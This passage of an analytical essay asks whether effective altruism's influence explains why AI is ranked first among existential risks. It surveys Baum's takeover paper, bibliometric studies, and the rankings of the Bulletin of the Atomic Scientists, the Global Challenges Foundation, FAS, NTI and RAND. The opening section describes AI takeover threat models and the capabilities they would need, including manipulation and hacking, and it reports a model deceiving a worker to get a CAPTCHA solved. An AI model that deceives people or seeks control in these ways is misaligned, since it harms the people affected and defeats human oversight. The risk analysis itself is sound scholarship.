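Baum considered two ways an AI takeover might happen. In one, a single system rapidly increases its own abilities and defeats anyone who tries to stop it. In the other, people hand more and more of the economy to many connected AI systems because this is profitable, until people depend on the systems, which no longer need them. Baum illustrated the first with a hypothetical model whose only goal is to predict the next piece of text. It turns the planet into a factory for making better predictions, and everyone dies as a side effect.

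He then listed seven characteristics that might make a takeover possible. The first six come from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The third column below gives Baum's findings about the models of the time, mostly from research published in 2022 and 2023.

| Characteristic | What the AI would do | What Baum found |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improve its own abilities | Models could help to train themselves in maths and coding, but people and investment drove most progress |
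| Strategizing | Pursue distant goals against clever opponents | Models failed simple planning tasks |
| Social manipulation | Get people to help it, knowingly or not | Models could deceive people but often made things up |
| Hacking | Break into computer systems for its own ends | Models were useful tools for human hackers |
| Technology research | Invent technology to use against people | Models were useful tools for human scientists |
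| Economic productivity | Earn money or replace human workers | Models raised some workers' output, but their makers were losing money |
| Dangerous goals | Want something that leads it to take over and cause a catastrophe | Unresolved |

Baum wrote the risk as R = P_T × P_K, where P_T is the chance that a system could take over and P_K is the chance that it would then do so and cause a catastrophe. P_T depends on the first six characteristics and P_K on the seventh. He didn't put numbers into the formula because nobody knows exactly which abilities a takeover needs or how they interact. For example, an AI that manipulates people well can get their passwords, which makes it better at hacking.

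These connections could change the answer a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a takeover needs all six abilities and a future model has a 50 percent chance of having each one. If the chances are independent, the model has a 1 in 64 chance of having all six. If the abilities always come together, because they all depend on general intelligence, the chance is 1 in 2.

Strategizing was the most important gap, because Baum found it hard to imagine a takeover without it. In one test, researchers asked GPT-4 for sentences that still make sense with the words in reverse order, as "Alice likes Bob" does. It offered "We need both to survive", which reverses to nonsense. Deception was a greater worry. A model had claimed to have poor eyesight to persuade a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, and in other research more advanced models were better at deceiving people.

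On his homepage, Baum (2026) says the paper found that models fall short on all seven characteristics, but the paper is less definite about the seventh. A text predictor might not know that a world exists outside its text, and so might not want to control it. Baum points out that such a model probably couldn't take over anyway, while one that understood the world well enough to take over might also see the advantage of extra computing power. Harmless goals are therefore less reassuring in more capable models.

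Baum concluded that existing models probably posed a low risk and that future ones posed a risk above zero that nobody could calculate. He recommended watching for progress on the seven characteristics and, if there was any, taking stronger measures such as halting development until the danger was resolved. He opposed Yudkowsky's proposal to stop the training of more powerful models worldwide and, if necessary, to destroy rogue data centres with airstrikes. Such an attack on a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war, and GCRI was set up to study trade-offs of this kind.

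AI has since advanced well beyond the models Baum assessed. AI agents now complete long software tasks by themselves and write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Baum said it would be a much bigger concern if models did most of the work of improving models, and that is now much closer. His list of warning signs is still useful, but his 2024 findings on planning, hacking and self-improvement apply to older systems.

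Baum's argument is a good example of what Goldman meant by examining an opinion critically. He took his list of abilities from Bostrom and had studied AI takeover on and off since 2011, but he still disagreed with Yudkowsky about how urgent the danger was. A follower of Bostrom or Yudkowsky would have been unlikely to write the paper. His argument does little to settle whether AI deserves first place, though, since a risk can be low at the moment and still be larger than the others.

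### From five staff to one

GCRI had five core staff in 2021 and 2022, when it spent about $350,000 a year. Coefficient Giving's AI grants in 2025 totaled about a thousand times that. De Neufville left at the end of 2021 and the ethicist Andrea Owe a year later. In late 2024 Barrett took a job at the Department of Homeland Security, which left Baum as the only core staff member, with Barrett as an adviser.

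In GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), Baum complained of "a siloed environment more interested in targeted work on specific risks" than in GCRI's work across risks. He didn't name any funders, though such a preference would affect an institute that depends on grants mainly through its funders. He also took full responsibility for GCRI's decline, wrote that it could have done much differently, and said he had considered closing it.

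GCRI might have grown if it had specialised in AI, since it had a long record of AI research and donors had much more money for AI by 2024 than in 2018. Instead it kept its broad agenda and almost disappeared, as we would expect if funders favoured institutes that focus on AI. The evidence that funders caused the decline is limited, though, because Baum is explaining his own institute's troubles and may have left out other causes. CSER kept a similarly broad agenda through the same years, but it had Cambridge's name and an endowment on the way.

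### Democracy, war and AI since 2025

Baum's view of AI hasn't changed much since the takeover paper. He still thinks language models are unlikely to take over soon, but finds the uncertainty worrying. In April 2025 he noted that experts disagreed sharply and gave a reason for his own doubts, the theory that language models are "bags of heuristics", or huge collections of separate rules of thumb with no general understanding behind them. Such a model might do well on familiar problems but badly on the unfamiliar ones that a takeover would involve. A year later he described the year's progress in AI as mixed and proposed a strategy for reducing the risk that took account of how difficult American politics had become. In July 2026 he wrote about recent AI cybersecurity incidents and the US government's response.

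He now writes mainly about democracy. After the 2024 US election, he feared that both global catastrophe and the loss of American democracy had become more likely, and he began a series of articles on how the two are connected. He traces much of the problem to the 1970s, when by his account Americans became more individualistic, less involved in civic life and less willing to have government solve social problems. One article discusses evidence that many Americans already see ordinary life as a catastrophe, which could make it hard to interest them in a future one.

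Baum includes himself in the criticism. Experts on risk usually give neutral technical advice to officials, and he now thinks this cuts ordinary citizens out and leaves nobody to push back when officials make bad decisions. He wants experts to help citizens organise instead. His main precedent is the 1980s campaign for nuclear arms control, which he believes helped to end the Cold War. He also welcomes today's opposition to data centres for its effect on AI companies. He admits that public campaigns can also do harm, citing opposition to nuclear power.

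War is the other large theme. In early 2026 GCRI published a collection of articles on world peace by outside experts, and Baum wrote about the risk of nuclear escalation in Ukraine and the consequences of the Iran war for nuclear proliferation, climate change and AI. In August he and four co-authors with military and security backgrounds published a report on how armed forces affect catastrophic risk, including through their research, pollution and disaster relief.

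Baum lists fifteen pieces from 2025 and 2026 as recent work on his homepage. Seven are in the democracy series, four are about war and the military, three are about AI, and one is about the ethics of outer space. AI's share is 20 percent, the same as its share of GCRI's academic articles since 2023.

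## What does the academic literature on global catastrophe cover?

AI gets more attention than any other danger in the academic literature on global catastrophe, with about a quarter of each year's papers. Climate change is close behind. AI's share is larger than at CSER, where it is perhaps a sixth of the work, and smaller than at GCRI, where it is about a third of the articles. The one-quarter figure comes from Jehn and colleagues, who searched for documents containing "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". Bostrom introduced "existential risk" in 2002, and a book he co-edited in 2008 made "global catastrophic risk" familiar, so the search was likely to favour authors who had read him.

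### Sorting papers by what they cite

Jehn and colleagues took the 3,437 documents from a search of OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic work, on 3 July 2024. They grouped the documents by shared references, a method called bibliographic coupling.

In an invented example, papers A and B both cite Bostrom's 2002 paper, Ord's *The Precipice* and an article about an AI arms race. Paper C, about smoke from cities burned in a nuclear war, cites Bostrom's paper and twenty climate studies that no other paper in the collection cites. The collection cites Bostrom's paper 200 times, Ord's book 100 times and the arms-race article 10 times. Each shared reference adds one divided by its number of citations to the strength of the link between two papers. The link between A and B is therefore 1/200 + 1/100 + 1/10 = 0.115, while the link between A and C is only 1/200 = 0.005. A program that looks for tightly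 linked groups would put A and B together and leave C out.

Jehn and colleagues added up each document's links and dropped any document with a total below two. A shares Bostrom's paper with 199 other documents, Ord's book with 99 and the arms-race article with 9, which gives 0.995 + 0.99 + 0.9, or about 2.9. C shares only Bostrom's paper, so its total is 0.995 and it would be dropped, even though it is about a global catastrophe and uses the right term.

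Roughly half of the 3,437 documents fell outside the main group, mostly because they shared few references with it and sometimes because OpenAlex had their reference lists wrong. The team checked these by hand and discussed the relevant ones separately. It also removed papers in which "existential risk" meant a danger to one patient or one industry. The nine authors read titles and abstracts from every cluster and voted to exclude eight, then dropped three more after a closer reading. That left 1,105 documents in ten clusters.

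An anonymous referee of the paper by Jehn and colleagues thought the method solid but noted that anyone repeating it would be unlikely to get exactly the same result, because so much depends on the readers' judgement. All nine readers already had experience of research on catastrophic risk, so people familiar with the field decided what belonged to it.

### What the ten clusters contain

| Cluster | Typical subjects |
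|---|---|
| Foundations | Definitions, ethics, how to estimate the chance of rare events |
| Artificial intelligence | Loss of control, arms races, near-term harms, the moral status of machines |
| Climate change | Worst-case warming, security, the dangers of cooling the planet artificially |
| Governance | International law and institutions, geoengineering |
| Pandemics | COVID-19, animal diseases that spread to people, how the public sees risk |
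| Transhumanism | Using technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds |
| Global resilience and food security | Feeding people when harvests or power grids fail |
| Risk management and mitigation | Disasters that set off other disasters, fragile supply chains |
| Reasoning and risk | Biases, science fiction, events that nobody foresees |
| Emerging biotechnologies, emerging futures | Synthetic biology, AI in the life sciences |

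If AI's one-quarter share holds across all the years, the AI cluster contains roughly 275 of the 1,105 documents. Nearly every other cluster also includes some discussion of AI. The clusters group documents by their references rather than their conclusions, so *The Precipice*, which ranks AI first, is in the food cluster.

A quarter of the papers are on AI, but not everyone who wrote them puts AI first. The AI cluster includes Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an arms race, in which competing teams give up safety for speed, and Sotala and Gloor's paper on futures in which most people survive but suffer terribly. It also includes work on faulty language software, on AI in government offices and on whether a machine could deserve moral consideration. Some of its authors think that others have overstated the danger from AI and that biotechnology or nuclear weapons deserve more attention.

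Climate change's second place also needs careful interpretation. Only two papers in that cluster ask what an existential risk from climate change would be. Huggel and colleagues include threats to the survival and basic needs of a single person, a community or a country, as well as of humanity. Under that definition, a rising sea that makes one island nation uninhabitable is an existential risk, though it falls far short of Bostrom's definition. Most papers in the pandemic cluster also use the term loosely, to mean something very bad.

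Many of the most prolific authors work at CSER, GCRI, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute or the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED). Seth Baum of GCRI and David Denkenberger of ALLFED have published the most. But Jehn and colleagues find that the foundations and food clusters are the only ones where a small group of authors wrote most of the papers. A much wider set of people wrote the AI papers.

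This counts against the simplest version of a founder effect, in which a few followers produce all the work on AI. A subtler version is still possible, because the many people who now write about AI risk start from much the same reading, and their papers share more references with the foundations cluster than with almost any other.

### The missing nuclear papers

Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, although scientists have studied it for about as long as climate change. The clusters include a few nuclear papers, such as one in which Pearce and Denkenberger calculated that 100 weapons would be enough for any country's deterrent, so a bigger arsenal only adds to the danger. They don't include recent simulations of nuclear winter and its effect on harvests. Researchers were studying nuclear war decades before Bostrom named existential risk, and most of them have never needed his terms.

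Jehn himself co-wrote one of the missing papers, a study of how seaweed could feed people after a nuclear war. The search missed it because the paper uses neither search term.

This can badly distort a comparison. Suppose scholars have written 5,000 papers on the effects of nuclear war and 500 on AI catastrophe. If 1 percent of the nuclear papers and half of the AI papers use one of the two terms, the search finds 50 nuclear papers and 250 AI papers. AI would appear to have five times as many papers as nuclear war, when it has a tenth as many.

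Climate research has the same problem. Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that their climate cluster mostly reflects how people in their own field think about climate change, rather than how climate scientists think about global catastrophe. The Stern Review, a famous 2006 British government report on the economics of climate change, discusses possible human extinction but isn't in the clusters. Asteroids and ecosystem collapse are also almost absent, although both have large literatures elsewhere.

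The order is very different in the United Nations' digital library. Boyd and Wilson searched it for mentions of existential hazards, and 69 percent of those they found concerned nuclear war. The UN isn't a neutral source either, since it has dealt with nuclear weapons for its whole existence. But the contrast suggests that the danger scholars or officials seem to care about most depends heavily on whose words are searched.

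### Has AI's share grown?

The literature grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to over 150 in 2023. If a quarter of the documents in each year were about AI, the number of AI papers would have risen about fifteenfold, from two or three to nearly forty, with no change in AI's share of the literature.

Jehn and colleagues report that the clusters' proportions have stayed fairly similar since 2010. The main changes they list are a steady decline in governance papers, a jump in pandemic papers in 2020 and the arrival of the food cluster in 2015. They also write that the field's attention to AI has "intensified over time". The number of AI papers has grown, but their account of the proportions gives little evidence that AI's share has grown too.

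AI's steady share of the collection is only weak evidence against the shared-evidence explanation. If researchers were turning to AI because of new evidence, its share should have risen after the first GPT models in 2018, and especially after ChatGPT in late 2022. But the collection ends in July 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT, and academic papers can take that long to write and publish.

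The field can shift its focus faster when a disaster happens. In 2020, the number of pandemic papers rose while every other cluster shrank or stayed the same size. Jehn and colleagues suspect that researchers set aside their usual subjects to work on COVID-19, in some cases outside academia.

A lot of AI research also never reaches a journal. Much of the technical work appears on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum, and when Kirchner and colleagues gathered such research in 2022, they found only a small fraction of it in ordinary academic outlets. The estimate of a quarter leaves out these forums, so it probably understates AI's share of the work done by the community that talks about existential risk. It also leaves out most scholars of nuclear war and climate change, so it probably overstates AI's share of research on catastrophe in general.

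### How two economists came to rank AI first

Ilan Noy and Tomáš Uher are economists at Victoria University of Wellington. Their profession had failed to foresee the 2008 financial crisis and was unprepared for the 2020 pandemic, so they asked what else it might be missing. Their paper, *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* (2022), compared solar flares, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics and AI whose goals conflict with humanity's. They concluded that AI most likely posed the highest risk of the four. They left out nuclear war and asteroids, saying they had picked the risks they considered most significant.

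Noy and Uher's conclusion looks like outside support for putting AI first, so its sources matter. For solar flares, they could draw on power-grid engineers, a report for the insurance market Lloyd's and the US National Research Council. One set of estimates put the worldwide cost of a long American blackout at 0.5 to 2.7 trillion dollars. For volcanoes, they used the geological record. One recent study of that record finds a super-eruption about every 17,000 years. For AI, they could find no estimate of the economic damage.

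Much of Noy and Uher's AI section retells Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument about machines that seek power. It includes the story of a system that turns the Earth into a paperclip factory, which they trace partly to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky. Their other sources include Ord, a Future of Life Institute web page, the institute's co-founder Max Tegmark, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher with an independent reputation.

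The ranking depends on three sources. Two are *The Precipice*, which Ord wrote at Bostrom's institute, and a paper by Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, ALLFED's founder. The third is an informal survey that Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg conducted among attendees at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. Participants put the chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction before 2100 at 5 percent, the highest figure for any danger in the survey. They gave engineered pandemics 2 percent and natural ones 0.05 percent.

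People who attend a conference on catastrophic risk in Bostrom's city are not a random sample of experts. Bostrom also co-wrote one of the two main surveys that Noy and Uher use to estimate when AI might match human abilities. By Barnett's test, Noy and Uher's ranking adds little, because a reader who knew their sources could easily have guessed it.

Noy and Uher exercised some judgement of their own. They chose which risks to compare, stressed how speculative the estimates were, and noted that some observers worry more about AI's lesser harms. But they didn't address arguments already in print that people had overstated the danger of extinction. In 2015, for example, Ben Goertzel argued that Bostrom and Yudkowsky confuse what is possible with what is likely.

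PreventionWeb, a United Nations website for people who work on disasters, then repeated the ranking. Its summary, *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?*, presents the conclusion that AI is the highest of the four risks as a finding of the study and mentions neither Ord nor the Oxford survey. A reader could reasonably think that disaster economists had reached this conclusion independently.

A review written today can use a broader set of sources. ÓhÉigeartaigh, who came to CSER from Bostrom's institute, supports his passage on AI with the views of AI scientists and a 2023 open letter signed by many leading technologists. If the AI scientists reached their views separately, this is better support than Noy and Uher had, even though ÓhÉigeartaigh is much closer to Bostrom than they are.

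### Does the field come from one school?

Several scholars in the field argue that a single group supplied its definitions and methods. Beard and Torres divide the field's history into three waves. The first writers were transhumanists, who want to use technology to transcend human limits. Longtermists close to effective altruism came next, and more recent writers have brought in ideas from disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. The transhumanism cluster looks like a remnant of the first wave, and the clusters on food and risk management fit the third.

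Cremer and Kemp call the original outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and say it combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being in the universe. They say the best-known books and papers draw on these beliefs, not that every author holds all three. Anyone who uses Bostrom's definition of existential risk therefore takes on a contested moral view, perhaps without noticing. Cremer and Kemp would separate the study of what could cause extinction from the question of why extinction would be bad.

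Cremer and Kemp's funding figures partly support the claim of a common origin. They report that by December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million to work on AI, $99 million to biosecurity and $37 million to projects on catastrophic risk in general. AI received 59 percent of that total, although not all of the AI grants concerned existential risk.

In May 2021, Cremer and Kemp counted 1,046 citations for Bostrom's two main papers and 24 for a 2018 paper by Liu and colleagues, which offers a different way to analyse risk. They call the comparison imperfect, and most of the gap comes from age. Bostrom's papers had been out for about nineteen and eight years, so they averaged roughly 39 citations a year each, compared with about 8 for the Liu paper. Bostrom therefore leads by about five to one per paper per year, rather than the roughly forty to one in total citations.

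Liu and colleagues borrow from disaster research the idea that damage depends on the hazard, on how exposed people are to it and on how vulnerable they are. A list of hazards can miss how one danger makes another worse. In an invented example, climate change has a 0.1 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe directly, but also adds one percentage point to the combined existential risk from war and disease. A list might include only the 0.1 percent, although the full contribution is 1.1 percent.

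The same correction could also raise AI's figure. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, whose paper is in the AI cluster, argue that existing AI systems could increase the risk of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change by weakening cybersecurity and raising political tension. A better method would therefore improve climate change's position most relative to asteroids, but might not move it past AI.

In 2022 Lalitha Sundaram and colleagues took up such criticisms and set out seven problems the field had to solve. They also discussed how few institutions do the research, and Jehn and colleagues find that mostly the same institutions still lead. Authors in the United States and Britain contribute around 60 percent of the publications, and researchers who live elsewhere find it hard to get started. About three-quarters of all authors are men, and none of the ten most prolific is a woman.

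None of this shows that the founders were wrong, and Cremer and Kemp accept that an unusual moral view may still be true. The fear of AI takeover also doesn't depend on the three beliefs. Someone who cares only about people alive today, and has no interest in settling space, still has a strong reason to prevent a takeover that could kill them. Baum has argued that concern for the near future alone is enough to justify most measures against global catastrophe. The techno-utopian outlook matters more for deciding how much priority extinction should get over lesser disasters, and so whether AI should come ahead of, say, a nuclear war that most people would survive.

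Jehn and colleagues had attributed the field's emphasis on AI to its origins, but a second anonymous referee of their paper replied that the field grew out of fears of nuclear war. The referee pointed out that the 2008 book on global catastrophic risks had a single chapter on AI and Bostrom's 2002 paper a single paragraph. According to the referee, researchers turned to AI later, after studying it more, and are very unlikely to turn back now that AI is advancing so fast.

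In reply, Jehn and colleagues added a passage on the anti-nuclear movement. They also removed a sentence naming Bostrom and Baum as early scholars who saw AI as a serious threat, and referred more generally to "early scholars". But they kept the claim that much of the early work under the new name gave AI major attention.

The Oxford survey supports them against the referee. In 2008, the year the book with one chapter on AI came out, people at the conference already thought AI was the most likely cause of human extinction, though they wrote mostly about other dangers. So the referee is probably right about the early research topics, but people at the conference ranked AI first before most of the AI research that might have justified it.

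Some people close to Bostrom have since disagreed with him, which would not happen if they were simply copying him. Jehn and colleagues list Milan Ćirković, his co-editor on the 2008 book, among the critics of the case for existential risk from AI. Vincent Müller, who ran a survey of AI experts with Bostrom, later wrote another of the critical papers with Michael Cannon. Critics have also worked and published within the field. Cremer was at Bostrom's institute when she and Kemp wrote their critique, and a 2024 anthology edited at CSER reprinted it.

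The critics also share a background. Beard, Kemp and Sundaram have all worked at CSER, and Kemp and Sundaram co-wrote the bibliometric study with seven others. If agreement among Bostrom's readers is weaker evidence than it seems, so is agreement among these critics. Their strongest points are those anybody can check, such as the grant totals and where the authors work.

### Feeding people after a catastrophe

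ALLFED is close to effective altruism but doesn't work mainly on AI. It studies how to feed people if something ruined the world's harvests. Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce published two papers in 2015, one comparing the cost-effectiveness of many unusual foods and the other, written with Baum and two others, on how to make the food supply more resilient. Most of the research in the food cluster builds on these papers.

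Researchers in this field have named two kinds of disaster. An "abrupt sunlight reduction scenario" is any event that fills the upper atmosphere with particles and cools the planet, such as a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption. "Global catastrophic infrastructure loss" is the failure of electricity grids around the world, perhaps because of a solar storm. In an earlier paper, Jehn and colleagues modelled the effect of both on the food trade and found that losing sunlight would be considerably worse than losing infrastructure. Other papers look at making food from microbes, from leaves or by chemical synthesis.

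Much of this work follows the same reasoning that led effective altruists to AI. ALLFED chose an extreme risk that few others were working on and looked for cheap ways to reduce it. According to Jehn and colleagues, the foundations cluster directly inspired the food research, and the two still cite many of the same works. Researchers can therefore adopt the definitions and reasoning of Bostrom's circle without focusing on AI.

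It is less clear that they rejected its ranking. Denkenberger's paper with Turchin is one of the three that Noy and Uher cite as ranking AI highest. He may think, as Founders Pledge might about nuclear diplomacy, that his effort does more good on a neglected problem than on the one he considers most dangerous. ALLFED shows that some people near effective altruism work on risks other than AI, but not that they rank those risks higher.

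ALLFED has had trouble paying for this choice. In 2025 it appealed on the Effective Altruism Forum for 800,000 dollars to avoid deep cuts to its programmes. Coefficient Giving's AI grants that year averaged more than 800,000 dollars a day. If ALLFED shrinks while AI groups grow, a larger share of the literature will be about AI, even if no researcher changes their mind about which danger is greatest.

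## What did writers and institutions with no tie to effective altruism put first?

Writers and institutions that came to existential risk independently of effective altruism put nuclear war, climate change and dangerous biology at the top of their lists. They usually include AI too, but rarely at the top, and mostly as something that makes war or disease worse. They are the nearest thing to a control group for the movement's ranking, though an imperfect one, because the earliest of them read some of the same futurists as Bostrom, and several of the institutions have since taken money from Open Philanthropy.

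### Three authors before the movement

The philosopher John Leslie published *The End of the World* in 1996, six years before Bostrom's first paper on existential risk. He gave humanity about a 30 percent chance of dying out within five centuries. Much of the book defends the "doomsday argument", which starts from our place in the order of human births. Perhaps 100 billion people have lived so far. If 200 trillion people will ever live, we're among the first 0.05 percent, which would be a remarkable coincidence. If only 200 billion will, our place is ordinary, and a thousand times more likely. According to the argument, someone who gave the smaller total a 1 percent chance and the larger one 99 percent should therefore raise the smaller one to about 91 percent. Many philosophers think the argument is flawed, though they disagree about where. Even if it's sound, it can't help rank the risks,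 because it counts equally in favour of any disaster that would end humanity early.

Leslie devoted his opening chapter to war, pollution and disease. AI took up a small part of the next one, "Other dangers". He worried that a computer fault might start a nuclear war. He also discussed Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who predicted that intelligent machines would take humanity's place and looked forward to it.

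Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, gave AI much more space in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (*Wired*, April 2000), but he didn't rank it above his other two worries, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He grouped the three because their products might copy themselves and because a few people might use them to do damage that once required a state. He wrote that a conversation in 1998 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with their machines, had alarmed him, and that he then read Moravec. He also quoted Leslie's estimate of 30 percent.

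Richard Posner, a US federal appeals judge known for applying economics to law, closely analyzed four dangers in *Catastrophe* (2004): asteroids, accidents in particle accelerators, global warming and bioterrorism. He made his most drastic proposals about bioterrorism, and Rees, in his book a year earlier, had also been most certain about biological dangers. Posner discussed superintelligent robots only briefly, in his opening survey. He agreed with Kurzweil that a machine as intelligent as a person would soon become far more intelligent, and he thought such machines might care as little for people as people do for chimpanzees.

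Posner's method may explain why he didn't analyze the danger from robots further. He put the cost of human extinction at a deliberately low $600 trillion, so a danger with a one in ten million chance of causing it each year has an expected cost of $60 million a year, which a government can compare with the cost of prevention. This calculation requires a probability, which physicists could at least argue about for accelerators, but in 2004 nobody had much basis for estimating one for robots.

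Outsiders therefore listed AI as a risk before the effective-altruist movement existed. Their passages about it trace back to Moravec and Kurzweil, both of whom Bostrom cited in 2002, along with Leslie's estimate. These writers got the topic from much the same people as Bostrom did, but they did not rank it first. Ranking AI first seems to have begun later, in the circle around Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

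### The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists

For sixty years the Doomsday Clock mainly measured nuclear danger. The board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists began to count climate change in 2007, and AI by January 2017 at the latest. That month, the Bulletin's *It is two and a half minutes to midnight* (2017) named AI among technologies that might one day pose a global threat. The board's main worry about AI was weapons that decide to kill without human input.

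AI may have come in a little earlier. *Scientists behind Doomsday Clock warn of impending Skynet future*, a TechRadar article by Fitzsimmons from about January 2016, connected the Clock with fears of uncontrollable technology and with a July 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons that the Future of Life Institute had organised. However, diplomats in Geneva had been discussing such weapons since 2014, so arms-control scientists could have learned about them without the institute.

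The board's concerns about AI have since changed with the news but remained tied to its other subjects. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Moment of historic danger* (2024), it singled out the combination of AI and biology, fearing that language models could help non-experts make and spread dangerous organisms.

On 27 January 2026 the board moved the Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The summary in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) starts with nuclear weapons and gives them the most space, then covers climate change and biology. It discusses AI as a tool for designing pathogens that people have no defence against, as a component of military systems, and as a source of disinformation that makes the other threats harder to deal with. The board asked the United States, Russia and China to agree on guidelines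 for military AI, "particularly in nuclear command and control systems".

The board described "mirror life", not AI, as a possible threat to all life on Earth. Mirror bacteria would be made of molecules that are mirror images of natural ones, so they might escape the predators and immune systems that keep ordinary bacteria in check. Nobody has made such bacteria, so the board was willing to take a hypothetical extinction risk seriously when the scientists who understood it warned about it.

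The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* has the fuller discussion. Six of its nine paragraphs are wholly or partly about AI, but none considers a system that pursues its own goals. The closest is a warning that relying too much on "black-box systems" in nuclear decisions could be dangerous even with a person in charge. News readers might have had a different impression, since the headline of PBS's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks closer to midnight* (2026) put AI ahead of climate change and nuclear war.

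The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists does not appear to depend much on effective-altruist money. Its *2025 Annual Report* lists revenue of $3.5 million for the 2025 financial year, with 34 percent from donors and 19 percent from foundation grants. In 2017 the Bulletin thanked the Carnegie Corporation, the MacArthur Foundation and the Ploughshares Fund, all long-standing supporters of work on nuclear weapons.

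But Jaan Tallinn has ties to the Bulletin too. He sits on its Board of Sponsors, a group of eminent people whom the Clock's board consults each year. In November 2025 he spoke at the Bulletin's annual fundraising event, which was about AI as an existential risk and raised more than $235,000. Eleven weeks later the Clock's board wrote about AI in much the same way as before. Tallinn had helped take Huw Price from general interest to founding a research centre, but he evidently had less influence on a board of specialists with its own eighty-year tradition.

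### The Global Challenges Foundation

László Szombatfalvy, whose money funds the foundation, worried mainly about climate change and other environmental damage, political violence, poverty and population growth. He thought the world needed stronger international institutions to deal with them.

The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* covers climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making and near-Earth asteroids. Two of the five are environmental, and pandemics aren't on the list. The authors include Johan Rockström, a leading environmental scientist, and none of those the foundation names is known mainly for work on AI takeover.

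Denise Garcia, a Northeastern University professor who studies the international politics of military AI, wrote the AI chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*. Armies already use AI to analyse intelligence and recommend actions, and Garcia worries that this will push them into wars that nobody chose. Faster analysis pressures commanders to decide before an enemy's system does. A system may also behave unpredictably when a battle doesn't resemble its training data, or when an enemy feeds it false information.

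The worst case involves nuclear weapons. A country normally has no reason to fire first, because it knows that enough of its missiles would survive an attack to strike back. If AI helped an enemy find those missiles, the country might lose that confidence and fire them while it still could. AI in early-warning systems could also cause more false alarms.

Garcia imagines a loss of control in which people start an escalation that they can't stop. But the machines in her account have no aims beyond the ones their users gave them, so her remedies are treaties, transparency between rivals and clear legal responsibility. A researcher worried about AI takeover would add work on giving the systems the right goals.

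The foundation hasn't always written about AI this way. In 2015 it published a report on twelve risks to civilisation, by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's institute. That report put the probability of AI escaping human control as high as 10 percent over a century, far above its figures for nuclear war or climate change. A year later the foundation produced its annual report with the Global Priorities Project. The foundation had the same founder and the same source of money in 2015 and 2025, so the change in how it treated AI must come largely from whom it asked to write.

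### The Federation of American Scientists and the Nuclear Threat Initiative

Like the Bulletin, the Federation of American Scientists dates from 1945 and grew out of the Manhattan Project. It is best known for estimating how many warheads each country has, and it publishes the estimates in the Bulletin. Today it works on science policy more widely, and foundations fund much of that work.

In 2026 the Federation of American Scientists produced two publications on AI with the Future of Life Institute. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing book for US policymakers, begins with risks that AI makes worse, including cyberattacks, disinformation and the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Converging Risks*, a longer report, came out of a series of meetings the two organisations held on biology, cybersecurity, nuclear risk and the military.

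*Converging Risks* describes three views of where AI is heading. The "mirage" view is that AI is overhyped. The "normal technology" view is that AI is powerful but manageable, and that most of the danger comes from hasty use and from giving more people dangerous abilities. The "autonomous power" view is that AI may become far more powerful than people and escape their control, "with potentially existential consequences". The report draws mostly on the last two.

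The analysis uses a formula from national security planning, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. AI could raise all three by making attackers more capable, adding weak points to complicated systems and leaving less time to limit the damage. Because the factors are multiplied, moderate increases in each produce a large increase in risk. If AI raised each factor in nuclear risk by a quarter, the risk would almost double (1.25³ ≈ 1.95).

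An institution that uses this formula is also unlikely to put AI first. In the example, AI accounts for nearly half of the resulting nuclear risk, but a list of dangers would still count all of that risk under nuclear war. The formula fits AI takeover less well. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that threat and vulnerability are hard to separate in this case, because a weakness in how people oversee an AI system could turn the system into the threat.

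The Federation's report departs from the pattern in the Bulletin and the Global Challenges Foundation, but it is also the only one of the three with an AI-focused partner. It's hard to say whether the Federation would have given the "autonomous power" view as much space without that partner, since anyone writing about AI policy in 2026 would have had reasons to include it.

The media owner Ted Turner and the former US senator Sam Nunn founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in 2001 to reduce the danger from nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Turner promised $250 million, and the investor Warren Buffett has also been a major donor. NTI's work on AI is closely tied to those dangers, and includes a 2021 study of AI in nuclear weapon systems and a 2023 study of AI and the life sciences.

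NTI has one of the clearest financial ties to effective altruism of these institutions, but the money was for biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Biosecurity Program Support* records a $6 million grant in October 2017, which Jaime Yassif investigated for the funder. NTI later announced another $1.9 million and said that Yassif would join its staff to carry out the projects this money funded. Open Philanthropy then gave $8 million over three years, followed by at least two more grants. NTI thus received both money and a staff member from Open Philanthropy, as a founder effect would require, but AI did not become a larger part of its work.

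### RAND's assessment for the US government

RAND, a research organisation that began in the 1940s as a project for the US air force, has produced the most systematic official comparison of catastrophic risks. Congress chose the subjects in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult experts on pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe climate change and "emerging technologies". The list doesn't name AI, but when Homeland Security commissioned the study from RAND, AI replaced "emerging technologies", and RAND moved synthetic biology into the chapter on pandemics.

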